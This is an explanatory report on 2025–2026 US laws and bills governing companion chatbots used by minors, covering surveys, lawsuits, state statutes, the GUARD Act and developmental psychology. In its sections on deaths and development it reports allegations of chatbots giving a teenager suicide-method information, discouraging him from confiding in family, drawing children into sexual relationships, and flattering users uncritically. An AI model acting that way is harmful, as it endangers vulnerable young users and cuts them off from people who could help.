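# Rules for companion chatbots used by minors: the US laws and proposals of 2025

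## The rules of 2025 and where they stand now

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Some products are built for this, such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented or borrowed characters, and Replika, which offers a single persistent friend. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also serve as companions for users who confide in them. In 2025, US lawmakers and regulators began to write rules for how these chatbots may deal with minors (people under 18). New York and California passed the first statutes, the Federal Trade Commission opened a study of seven companies, and a group of senators proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors. Little more than a year later, both states have passed second laws that go much further.

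### How many teenagers use them

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, published the best-known figures on teenagers' use of AI companions in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* in July 2025. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that spring. Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. A third had used one for social interaction or relationships, ranging from practising conversation to friendship and romance. Among users, 31% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, and 33% had discussed a serious matter with a companion instead of a person.

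The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025 about chatbots of every kind. It found that 64% used them and about three in ten did so daily. Of the teenagers surveyed, 59% used ChatGPT and only 9% used Character.AI. Pew reported in February 2026 that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

The narrower product oddly has the larger share of users, probably in part because Common Sense counted everyone who had ever tried a companion, and some teenagers may have counted ChatGPT as one. The 72% is therefore a poor measure of how many have anything like a relationship with a chatbot. A figure between Pew's 12% and Common Sense's third seems fairer. Even 12% would be roughly two and a half million American teenagers.

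### The deaths and the Meta document

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. Her complaint alleged that the product drew children into emotional and sexual relationships and that the company did not respond adequately when her son wrote about suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech under the First Amendment. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this suit and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

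Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had become his closest confidant, had given him information about suicide methods and had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI disputes that its product caused his death. Raine used a general assistant, whereas Setzer used an app built for roleplay, so a law confined to products sold as companions would not have covered Raine's case.

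Other families have come forward since. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

On 14 August 2025, twelve days before the Raines filed suit, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The document showed legislators that Meta's own staff had permitted this behaviour in writing, whereas a company sued over a death can call it an exception or dispute its cause.

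### The instruments of 2025

The Meta report, the Raine lawsuit, the passage of two California bills, the Commission's study and the federal bill all came within eleven weeks. Governor Kathy Hochul had already signed New York's companion law in May 2025 as part of the state budget, and it took effect on 5 November. It requires operators, the companies or people that make a chatbot available, to tell users that they are not talking to a human and to keep a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The law is still in force. It protects both adults and children, and *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) points out that it has no heightened duties for minors.

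Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The signed text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), sets some duties toward all users and three more toward users the operator knows are minors. For these minors, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI, give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. These three duties are in force but will soon end.

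Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. The bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had passed both houses and would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if the product was not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Tobey and colleagues describe a similar Connecticut law of 2026, which forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if specified harmful interactions are reasonably foreseeable.

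On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. These orders require companies to provide information for a study, without accusing them of breaking the law, and they impose no rules on chatbots. In a separate investigation of possible violations, the Commission issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 about AI security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That investigation is not about companion chatbots.

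Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, with colleagues from both parties, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors nationwide, require age verification, and make it a crime for a company to offer minors chatbots that engage in certain sexual conduct or encourage self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The reported text (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026) went on the Senate calendar, the list of bills ready for the full chamber, on 11 May, but the bill has not become law.

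### The state laws of 2026

States continued to legislate while the GUARD Act was pending. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) put the number of state chatbot safety bills at nearly 100 by August 2026 and warned that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance while doing little to protect children. McQue describes companies' efforts to have the rules written so that they exclude some of the companies' key products.

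Far fewer bills became law. On 1 September 2026, Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a crisis protocol, which is an operator's procedure for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, and disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. They differ more in which products they cover and what they require for minors.

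New York and California then revisited their first attempts. Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that an operator must either determine the age of every user or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that admits minors has many further duties, most of which don't apply if it identifies and excludes them. On 28 October, Hochul signed New York's S9051B, which prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

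California's change of law may leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. As Eichen and Leong describe it, Adam's Law repeals SB 243's three duties toward known minors and replaces them with its own. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. Their analysis does not address the six months in between. If the repeal takes effect in January, no California companion chatbot statute would require an operator to remind a 14-year-old to take a break, or to take measures against sexually explicit material for that user, until July. A clause postponing the repeal would close the gap, and a court might read the two dates together to avoid such a strange result.

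This would probably matter less in practice than it first appears. SB 243's crisis protocol and the notice it requires wherever a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human are not among the three duties, and both protect users of all ages. Ordinary liability for defective products and deceptive business practices also continues, because SB 243 expressly leaves other law untouched. An operator would gain little by removing its safeguards for half a year, particularly with New York's stricter law in force from January 1.

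The California Supreme Court held in *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977) that repealing a statute can end a claim based solely on it, even after the suit has begun, unless the legislature preserves the claim. A family suing over a chatbot's failure to show the required reminders in 2026 would need to check whether Adam's Law preserves claims under the old provisions.

### Congress and the possibility of an override

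Congress can override all of these state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. A federal child-safety law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could bar states from requiring more. Much of the argument in Washington in 2026 has been about which it should do.

The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes a package that would make chatbots disclose that they are AI, let states adopt stronger safeguards and leave state AI laws in force. A coalition of 44 state attorneys general nevertheless warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. The House left out a provision that the Senate's sponsors consider central, a general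 duty of care requiring online platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind.

The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the Senate's rival package on 5 August. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists four bills. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) contains the duty of care, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act deal with chatbots, and the fourth bill deals with AI toys. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that a fifth bill, on age verification for pornography sites, failed to advance because the committee lacked a quorum. The package does not include the GUARD Act, which went through a different committee.

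Proposals to override state AI laws have come from the House, the White House and the Senate. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported a House draft in June that would suspend state laws on AI development. A few days later, the White House was offering Congress passage of KOSA and federal age verification, among other things, in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI firms and giving the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

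Some versions might not cover companion laws, which mostly govern how a finished product treats its users rather than how AI is developed. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI regulation also asked that the administration's own legislative proposal spare child-safety laws. The White House offer in June suggests that by then the administration was using child safety as a bargaining chip as well as treating it as an exception.

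As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides the state companion laws, and neither child-safety package has become law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then, including the GUARD Act, lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the states may move faster than Congress, and little in the record of 2026 suggests otherwise.

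### Who can enforce the rules

| Instrument | Dates | Status, early December 2026 | Enforcement and penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York companion law | Signature May 2025; effect 5 Nov 2025 | In force | State attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Signature 13 Oct 2025; effect 1 Jan 2026 | In force; Adam's Law replaces the duties toward minors | Injured persons; injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, legal fees |
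| California AB 1064 | Veto 13 Oct 2025 | No legal force | Proposal: attorney general, $25,000 per violation; also suits by harmed children |
| Federal Trade Commission orders | 11 Sept 2025 | A study, with no rules for chatbots | Courts can compel answers; no penalty for the practices described in them |
| GUARD Act | Introduction 28 Oct 2025; committee approval 30 Apr 2026 | Bill on the Senate calendar | Proposal: US and state attorneys general, up to $250,000 per violation; criminal penalties |
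| Adam's Law (California SB 1119) | Signature 10 Sept 2026; effect 1 Jan 2027, most duties 1 July 2027 | Law, not yet in effect | Compliance checks include independent audits |
| New York S9051B | Signature 28 Oct 2026; effect 1 Jan 2027 | Law, not yet in effect | State attorney general; damages, shutdown of the chatbot, destruction of data |

SB 243 is unusual in this list because it relies on a private right of action, the right of an injured person to sue without waiting for a public authority. Its text names no public enforcer. A claimant must have suffered "injury in fact" as a result of a violation, which can be hard to prove. If a 15-year-old chats for seven hours and the operator never shows the break reminder, the operator has broken the law, but it's unclear what injury the teenager could claim.

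The statute also does not settle how to count the violations. Reminders were due after three hours and after six, so the operator may have committed one violation or two. The difference is $1,000 for one user and $100 million for 100,000 users in the same position. Companies therefore worry more about the fixed sum than a grieving family would, because parents who can prove that a violation led to a child's death would claim actual damages far above it.

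Provisions for private lawsuits have fared badly in Congress. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from a privacy group that supports the bill, notes that the committee removed its private right of action. The GUARD Act relies on public enforcers, and IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* gives its maximum civil penalty as $250,000 per violation, compared with $100,000 in the original bill. The digital rights group EFF objects that penalties this large, combined with vague standards, would lead small developers to block younger users entirely. The bill would ban companions for minors anyway, so the objection is strongest for other conversational tools that a cautious developer might withdraw.

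Public enforcement depends on who holds office and what they choose to pursue. Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in the November elections, Lau and colleagues report. Two of these states, Georgia and Iowa, have companion laws that start in 2027. Attorneys general can also act without such laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their ordinary consumer protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News. New York's attorney general will face a difficulty in January because several of the prohibitions in S9051B are broad or lack definitions. In the same ABC News report, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

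## What healthy development would mean as a legal standard

Healthy development is a child's growth in abilities, relationships, independence and sense of self. A child can fall behind in all of these without an injury that a court would recognise, so a law that protected development would have to cover more than one that only prevented harm. It would also have to describe what children need to grow up well, which psychologists have studied for most of a century, though their answers are more useful to parents than to people drafting laws.

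### What children need from other people

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory from the 1950s onwards. Attachment is a child's emotional bond with the adults who care for them. It is secure when the child has learned from experience that a caregiver will respond to distress, and this confidence lets the child explore and come back when something goes wrong. Prinstein (2025), chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), explained the theory to a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. His main worry about attachment was AI toys for toddlers, who can't reliably tell a talking bear from a person. He called the consequences unknown but probably damaging.

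Children learn to resolve conflict with friends in a way that parents can't easily teach, because a friend can leave. Two children who quarrel and want to stay friends have to work out what the other is upset about, and one of them usually has to give way. Prinstein argues that these small conflicts build empathy and compromise, and that a chatbot that agrees with everything offers no practice in either. *AI Chatbots* (2026), advice to parents from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, also holds that young people must learn to handle disagreement and tension. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a viewpoint article in a paediatrics journal, observes that relationships with AI often involve no negotiation or sacrifice.

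This is a plausible extrapolation from research on human friendship, but that research has limits. Prinstein cites findings that teenagers who get on well with their peers have less anxiety, depression and substance abuse over the next forty years, but an easy temperament or a stable home could produce both the friendships and the later health. He also argues that every hour with a chatbot is an hour in which a teenager is not developing social skills with people. That is a loss only if the teenager would otherwise have spent the hour with people rather than, for example, watching television alone.

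Adolescents also have to become less dependent on their parents and decide what sort of person to be. Erik Erikson considered forming an identity the central task of adolescence. James Marcia later divided it into exploration, when teenagers try out beliefs, styles and friends, and commitment, when they keep some of them. Exploration goes better with some privacy from parents and with people who react honestly. A companion chatbot could provide the privacy, and the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling Patients and Families on Using AI Chatbots* lists "a rehearsal space for relationships" among the possible benefits for young adolescents. But a chatbot that admires everything teenagers try gives them poor information about what to keep.

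Self-determination theory has the shortest list of needs. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) name three and treat them as necessary conditions for psychological growth and well-being. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions are one's own, competence is the sense that one can do things well, and relatedness is the sense of caring about other people and mattering to them. A person can act autonomously while relying on others, as when a teenager asks her mother's advice because she values it.

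Self-determination theory is an awkward test for companion chatbots, because researchers usually measure its three needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness) by asking people how they feel. A teenager may well feel freer, more capable and less alone after an hour with a chatbot, but those feelings don't show whether she has become any better at friendship. Research on attachment and conflict is a better guide to that.

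### The same needs at 8, 13 and 17

An 8-year-old still takes most troubles to a parent or another familiar adult. Friends are mainly people to play with, quarrels tend to be about fairness, and much of the child's confidence comes from learning to do things such as read or swim. Prinstein's testimony covers early childhood up to 6 and adolescence from about 10, but not the years between. A review of generative AI in the journal *Pediatrics* does cover those years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it sorted possible effects into three stages: birth to 5, 6 to 11, and 12 and older. The review drew on 55 published works, nearly three dozen of them peer-reviewed studies. The rest included news articles, blog posts and pending bills, which suggests there was little research to review.

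Children of 8 know that a robot is a machine, but they can still treat it as a friend. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) let 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, which an experimenter then put in a closet even though it objected. Most of the children believed that it had feelings and that they could trust it with secrets. The 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children, though more than half still saw it as a social being. A hidden person controlled the robot because no machine at the time could have kept up the conversation, but current chatbots can.

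At 13, friends matter more than before, and their approval matters enormously. Prinstein attributes this to the order in which the brain matures. Regions that respond to attention and praise develop quickly at puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and impulse control, is not mature until the mid-20s. He describes the result as "all gas pedal and weak brakes". A chatbot that replies immediately and with praise should therefore appeal strongly to a 13-year-old. The American Academy of Pediatrics adds that early adolescents are still working out who they are, which may make them more vulnerable to such design features. Brain research doesn't supply a legal age limit, however, since a law protecting everyone whose prefrontal cortex is still maturing would also cover 22-year-olds.

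Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries and found that reasoning reached adult levels at about 16, while measures of maturity such as restraint kept improving past 18. A 17-year-old can thus think through a decision about as well as an adult when calm, but less well when upset or with other people. They mostly need their parents to let them make their own decisions and to be there when these turn out badly. Within a year they will be free to use any companion chatbot on the market.

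The APA's 2025 advisory on AI and adolescents, as Kaminske summarises it in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, recognises that advice that fits a 12-year-old may not fit a 16-year-old, and that young people of the same age vary in maturity. The main American companion laws give everyone under 18 the same protections.

### Three aims a rule can have

Suppose a 13-year-old tells a companion chatbot that her best friend left her out of a party and that she never wants to speak to the friend again. The chatbot agrees that the friend is worthless.

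A rule meant only to prevent injury, like those about suicide and sexual material, would not apply to this conversation unless the girl showed signs of danger. A rule meant to protect the conditions of development might also forbid the chatbot from urging her to drop the friend or telling her that nobody else understands her, because either could cut her off from people she needs. A rule meant to promote flourishing would require the operator to make the chatbot do some good, for example by helping her see the friend's side or work out what to say on Monday.

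Liberal legal systems, which leave people largely free to choose their own idea of a good life, tend to stop at the first or second aim. Almost everyone agrees that a child should not be injured, but people agree much less on what a child should become. American constitutional law reflects this. In *Reno v. Flores* (1993), the Supreme Court accepted the child's best interests as a proper test for deciding custody between two parents but declined to apply it to everything a government does with children. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), the Court protected a fit mother's decision about visits from a judge who thought a different decision would be better. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, in part because the state could not show that the games caused harm. A legislature that expects a free-speech challenge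 therefore has good reason to write its law in terms of preventing injuries.

There is still a case for a law that covers more than injuries, because nobody can sue over a friendship that never formed, and such losses may be larger in total. States already pursue more than safety when they make children go to school. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off choices the child will later want to make. This supports at least the second aim. Without regulation, the company makes the decision rather than families. Someone there has already decided how the chatbot will respond to the girl and her party, perhaps to keep her in the app longer.

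The objections to the third aim are stronger. Families would disagree about whether the girl should forgive her friend or let the friendship end. Many don't regard growing independence from parents as a goal, and expect a 17-year-old to defer to them. A chatbot that sends every troubled teenager to a parent could seriously harm a gay boy whose parents would throw him out. A duty to promote flourishing would make the operator choose among these ideas of childhood, and it would have to learn a great deal about each child to choose well. Ambrose would leave such choices to parents, with better parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. That approach respects disagreement, but it relies on parents understanding the products, and Prinstein says most have no experience with them.

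The second aim is the most defensible. Under almost any idea of a good life, a child needs sleep, an adult to turn to and some people who will disagree with her. A law can prohibit products from undermining these without prescribing how anyone should make use of them.

### The legal texts that come closest

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) contains the best-known developmental standard in law. Article 3 makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The word "a", rather than "the", means that a child's interests weigh heavily but other interests may outweigh them. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' guidance when it is consistent with "the evolving capacities of the child", so that adults have less control as the child matures. The United States signed the convention in 1995 but is the only UN member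 that has not ratified it, so an American family can't rely on it in court.

In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied these articles to digital products. The Committee calls best interests "a dynamic concept" that must be assessed in context, and it wants states to make those interests a primary consideration in both the design and the regulation of the digital environment. General comments guide how the convention is interpreted but are not binding. On the comment's fifth anniversary, a joint letter published by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation (2026) urged states to protect everyone under 18 while recognising children's "diversity and evolving capacities". A law can do both if it covers everyone under 18 but does not treat them all alike.

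A best-interests test is hard to apply even to a single child. The legal scholar Robert Mnookin pointed out in 1975 that a custody judge has to predict how a child will fare in each home and then decide which outcome is better, with little agreement on which values to use. The judge at least hears evidence about that child, whereas a chatbot operator would have to make the same judgement for millions of children it has never met.

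The UK has turned the principle into something closer to a design procedure. *Age appropriate design*, a code from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator, sets fifteen standards for online services that children are likely to use. The first is best interests. According to the ICO's *Best interests of the child*, a service that processes children's data must consider what those children need and how to support those needs, taking account of their age and using outside experts where necessary. An annex describes five stages of childhood, and children of 8, 13 and 17 fall into three different ones (6 to 9, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17). The ICO also wants services to help children "explore, play and grow online", which is an ambition of the third kind.

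The code governs personal data, which limits its use against companion chatbots. It plainly covers a chatbot's memory of what a child said last week, but it is harder to say whether it covers flattery. Parliament has since written part of the code's approach into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* explains that, from 5 February 2026, services likely to be used by children must take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design their data handling. These matters include the fact that children have different needs at different ages and stages of development. California passed its own age-appropriate design code in 2022, but a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds in September 2023, before it took effect.

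### What the professional bodies advise

The APA published its advisory in June 2025, before any of the main companion laws took effect. According to Prinstein, its central message is that AI systems designed for adults are unsuitable for young people, who need safeguards that fit their development. Gallagher (2025), in *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*, quotes its warning that adolescents may struggle to distinguish a chatbot's "simulated empathy" from human understanding, and so may trust it too much. The advisory's practical suggestions include periodic notices that the user is talking to a bot and prompts to seek out real people (WRVO, 2025). Within months, California made the notices, which are much easier to specify, a legal duty, but it required the prompts only in a crisis.

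A second advisory, by the American Psychological Association (2025), covers chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health. It finds that products such as Character.AI and ChatGPT have "little to no evidence-base" for this use and little monitoring once they are on the market.

Newer guidance is more specific, but the professions don't quite agree. In July 2026, AACAP told parents that companions are not safe for children and advised discouraging teenagers from using them "until they are mature enough". The American Academy of Pediatrics, writing for doctors a month earlier, considered it unrealistic to tell families to avoid all chatbots, though it passed on Common Sense Media's recommendation that nobody under 18 use companions. *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy brief from the Society for Research in Child Development, proposes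 keeping AI "task-bound" for children. A chatbot could help with fractions, but it should avoid open-ended, friend-like conversation and direct a child with emotional problems to trusted adults. The brief says that the evidence on children still lags behind the products.

The example of the girl with the party shows where these positions differ. If she uses a chatbot to rehearse an apology to her friend, that is arguably a bounded task, and the paediatricians would count it as a possible benefit. If she comes back every evening for a month to talk about the friend, SRCD would want the chatbot to have sent her to an adult long before the month was over. A parent or doctor who knows her can tell roughly when the rehearsal has become a substitute for talking to other people, but a statute would have to set a number of evenings or leave the judgement to someone.

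The APA now also works with OpenAI, one of the companies whose products it wants regulated. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a collaboration to bring psychological science into the company's thinking about young users. The collaboration may give psychologists some influence over design, but it is also a reason to compare the APA's future advice with that of other bodies.

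### Rules, standards and proxies

A legal command is a rule if its content is settled before anyone acts, and a standard if a court or regulator fills in the content afterwards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because the legislature must first determine the right limit. Standards usually cost more to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would think and the court has to decide again in each case. People are also more likely to comply with a command when they can easily find out what it means.

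Rules make most sense for conduct that is common and much the same each time, because the work of writing a rule is done once and the rule can then be applied many times. Conversations with companion chatbots are very common, but the products change within months and the right limits are largely unknown. An operator also knows far more about its users than a legislature does. A standard such as "act in the child's best interests" would let the operator use that knowledge, but would also let it interpret the standard in its own favour.

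American television regulation faced a similar problem. The Children's Television Act of 1990 set an ambitious standard by requiring stations to serve the educational and informational needs of children. In 1992, an advocacy group, the Center for Media Education, found stations listing cartoons such as *The Jetsons* and *G.I. Joe* as educational. The Federal Communications Commission responded in 1996 with a guideline of three hours a week of programmes made specifically to educate. It is easy to check whether a station has met the guideline, but counting hours doesn't measure whether children learned anything.

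The three hours are a proxy, something easy to observe that a rule regulates in place of what legislators care about. Age is a proxy for maturity, and minutes of use are a proxy for unhealthy attachment to a product. Proxies are easy to check and give companies fair warning. They are also politically attractive, because legislators can agree on a number even if they would never agree on what a good childhood is. Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. This matters for proxies because much of their crudeness comes from simplicity. A legislature could write one rule for 8-year-olds and another for 17-year-olds, but it would then need a way to tell them apart.

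### Four questions for judging a proxy

Four questions help separate better proxies from worse ones: does the proxy track the harm, whom does it wrongly include or leave out, can someone comply with it without helping the child, and can a court apply it? The minimum driving age, about 16 in most American states, illustrates these questions.

Age predicts the risk of a fatal crash fairly well. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile driven as drivers aged 20 and over. But part of the difference comes from inexperience, which age doesn't measure.

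The minimum driving age bars a careful 15-year-old who lives ten miles from school but allows a reckless 30-year-old to drive. Legislators accept barring the careful teenager because he will be old enough within a year or so. Some also make exceptions where waiting would be a greater hardship. Rural South Dakota, for example, lets some 14-year-olds drive alone during the day. To deal with reckless adults, legislators rely on other laws, such as those against speeding and drunk driving.

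The third question exposes the main weakness. A teenager can reach 16 without having learned anything about driving. States therefore added graduated licensing, which requires a period of supervised practice and then limits night driving and passengers for a time. In a 2011 study, Scott Masten and colleagues compared states with strong, weak and no programmes. Strong programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. One possible explanation is that some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied, and then started with less practice. If so, the rules protected them at 16 partly by postponing the risk.

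The driving age does extremely well on the last question because a court needs only a date of birth. A standard such as "mature enough to drive" would require an assessment of every teenager and invite appeals from parents. But this advantage depends on the licence, which shows a police officer the driver's age and which the state issues only after checking documents. The operator of a chatbot often has only the date that the user typed in.

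## Which products and which users the rules cover

There is no agreement on what separates companion chatbots from other chatbots. Adam Raine, for example, used ChatGPT, a general assistant. Some legislators have defined companion chatbots by what a system can do, others by what its maker designed it for or how it behaves. New York's newest law barely distinguishes them from other chatbots.

### What a chatbot can do

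California's SB 243 covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It mentions two features of such systems: human-like traits and the ability to keep up a relationship from one conversation to the next. The definition depends on what a product can do, not on what its maker intended or how a particular person uses it. An assistant that could become a lonely teenager's confidant is therefore a companion chatbot even for someone who only asks it about fractions. Adam's Law keeps this definition.

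The definition introduces the two features with "including", which leaves it unclear whether a system must have both. Eichen and Leong read the definition as requiring memory of past interactions. But "including" usually introduces examples, and on that reading a warm, talkative chatbot with no memory of past interactions could still qualify.

The phrase "social needs" caused more argument. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, asked in 2025 whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews would be meeting them. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee answered by citing the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which social needs are needs for belonging that friends, partners and family usually meet. They wrote that a mock interview would not typically amount to such a relationship. The staff explained the phrase but overlooked the word "capable"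 in the bill. They wrote about chatbots "designed or used" to fulfil emotional needs, a narrower test than the bill's. An interview coach built on a large language model can probably also act as a friend unless its maker has prevented it.

The staff wanted the rules to cover general assistants. They cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after asking it to play an inattentive boyfriend.

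### What it is for and how it behaves

New York's first companion law covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". Under the definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), the system must use information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The law covers only systems that do all three, so a chatbot that never asks about feelings until the user mentions them is not an AI companion in New York, even if it remembers earlier sessions. SB 243 has no such list of requirements, which is why the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls that law's definition slightly broader.

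An early draft of California's vetoed AB 1064 covered systems whose makers intended them to meet social needs or could foresee that use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064*. The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), instead adopted New York's three features but dropped the word "designed".

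The GUARD Act also began with a design test, defining an AI companion as a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated companionship, friendship, therapy or other emotional exchanges with the user. That definition clearly covers Replika, which is advertised as a companion. The maker of a general assistant could argue that it had designed a tool for work, though "facilitate" sets a low bar and a prosecutor might cite the assistant's friendly tone. The original bill also required an account and an age check for every AI chatbot, not just companions.

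The version that the U.S. Senate committee reported in May 2026 limits accounts and age checks to companions, and it defines a companion by its behaviour. The chatbot must act "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". It must also do at least one of the following:

- persistently express affection for the user or attachment to them
- engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user"
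- keep up a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

EFF acknowledges that this is narrower but objects that it could still cover a customer service chatbot that recognises frustration and responds with sympathy. The bill excludes chatbots that give only contextual replies and can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose, so a bank's chatbot that refuses to discuss anything but banking should be exempt, but one that also chats about football may not be. If "sustained" describes only the relationship and not the emotional interaction, a single kind reply to an upset teenager could be enough to bring a chatbot under the bill.

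New York's second law has a very broad scope. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition requires no relationship, emotion or memory, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all seem to fit it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that settles whether they do.

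Being covered means different things under different laws, so an equally broad definition can be reasonable in one law and excessive in another. S9051B forbids certain features in conversations with minors and leaves the rest of the product available. SB 243 mostly requires notices and a crisis protocol. The GUARD Act's definition determines whether a minor may use the product at all, so a mistake in it has much more serious consequences.

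### What the exemptions leave out

In July 2025, SB 243 exempted only customer service chatbots. By September, the Assembly had added exemptions for other products and removed a requirement for independent audits, as a floor analysis for the California Legislature records. The signed law has three exemptions:

- **Business tools.** The law exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance.
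- **Video games.** A bot inside a game is exempt if it can talk only about the game. It must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- **Smart speakers.** A stand-alone voice assistant is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

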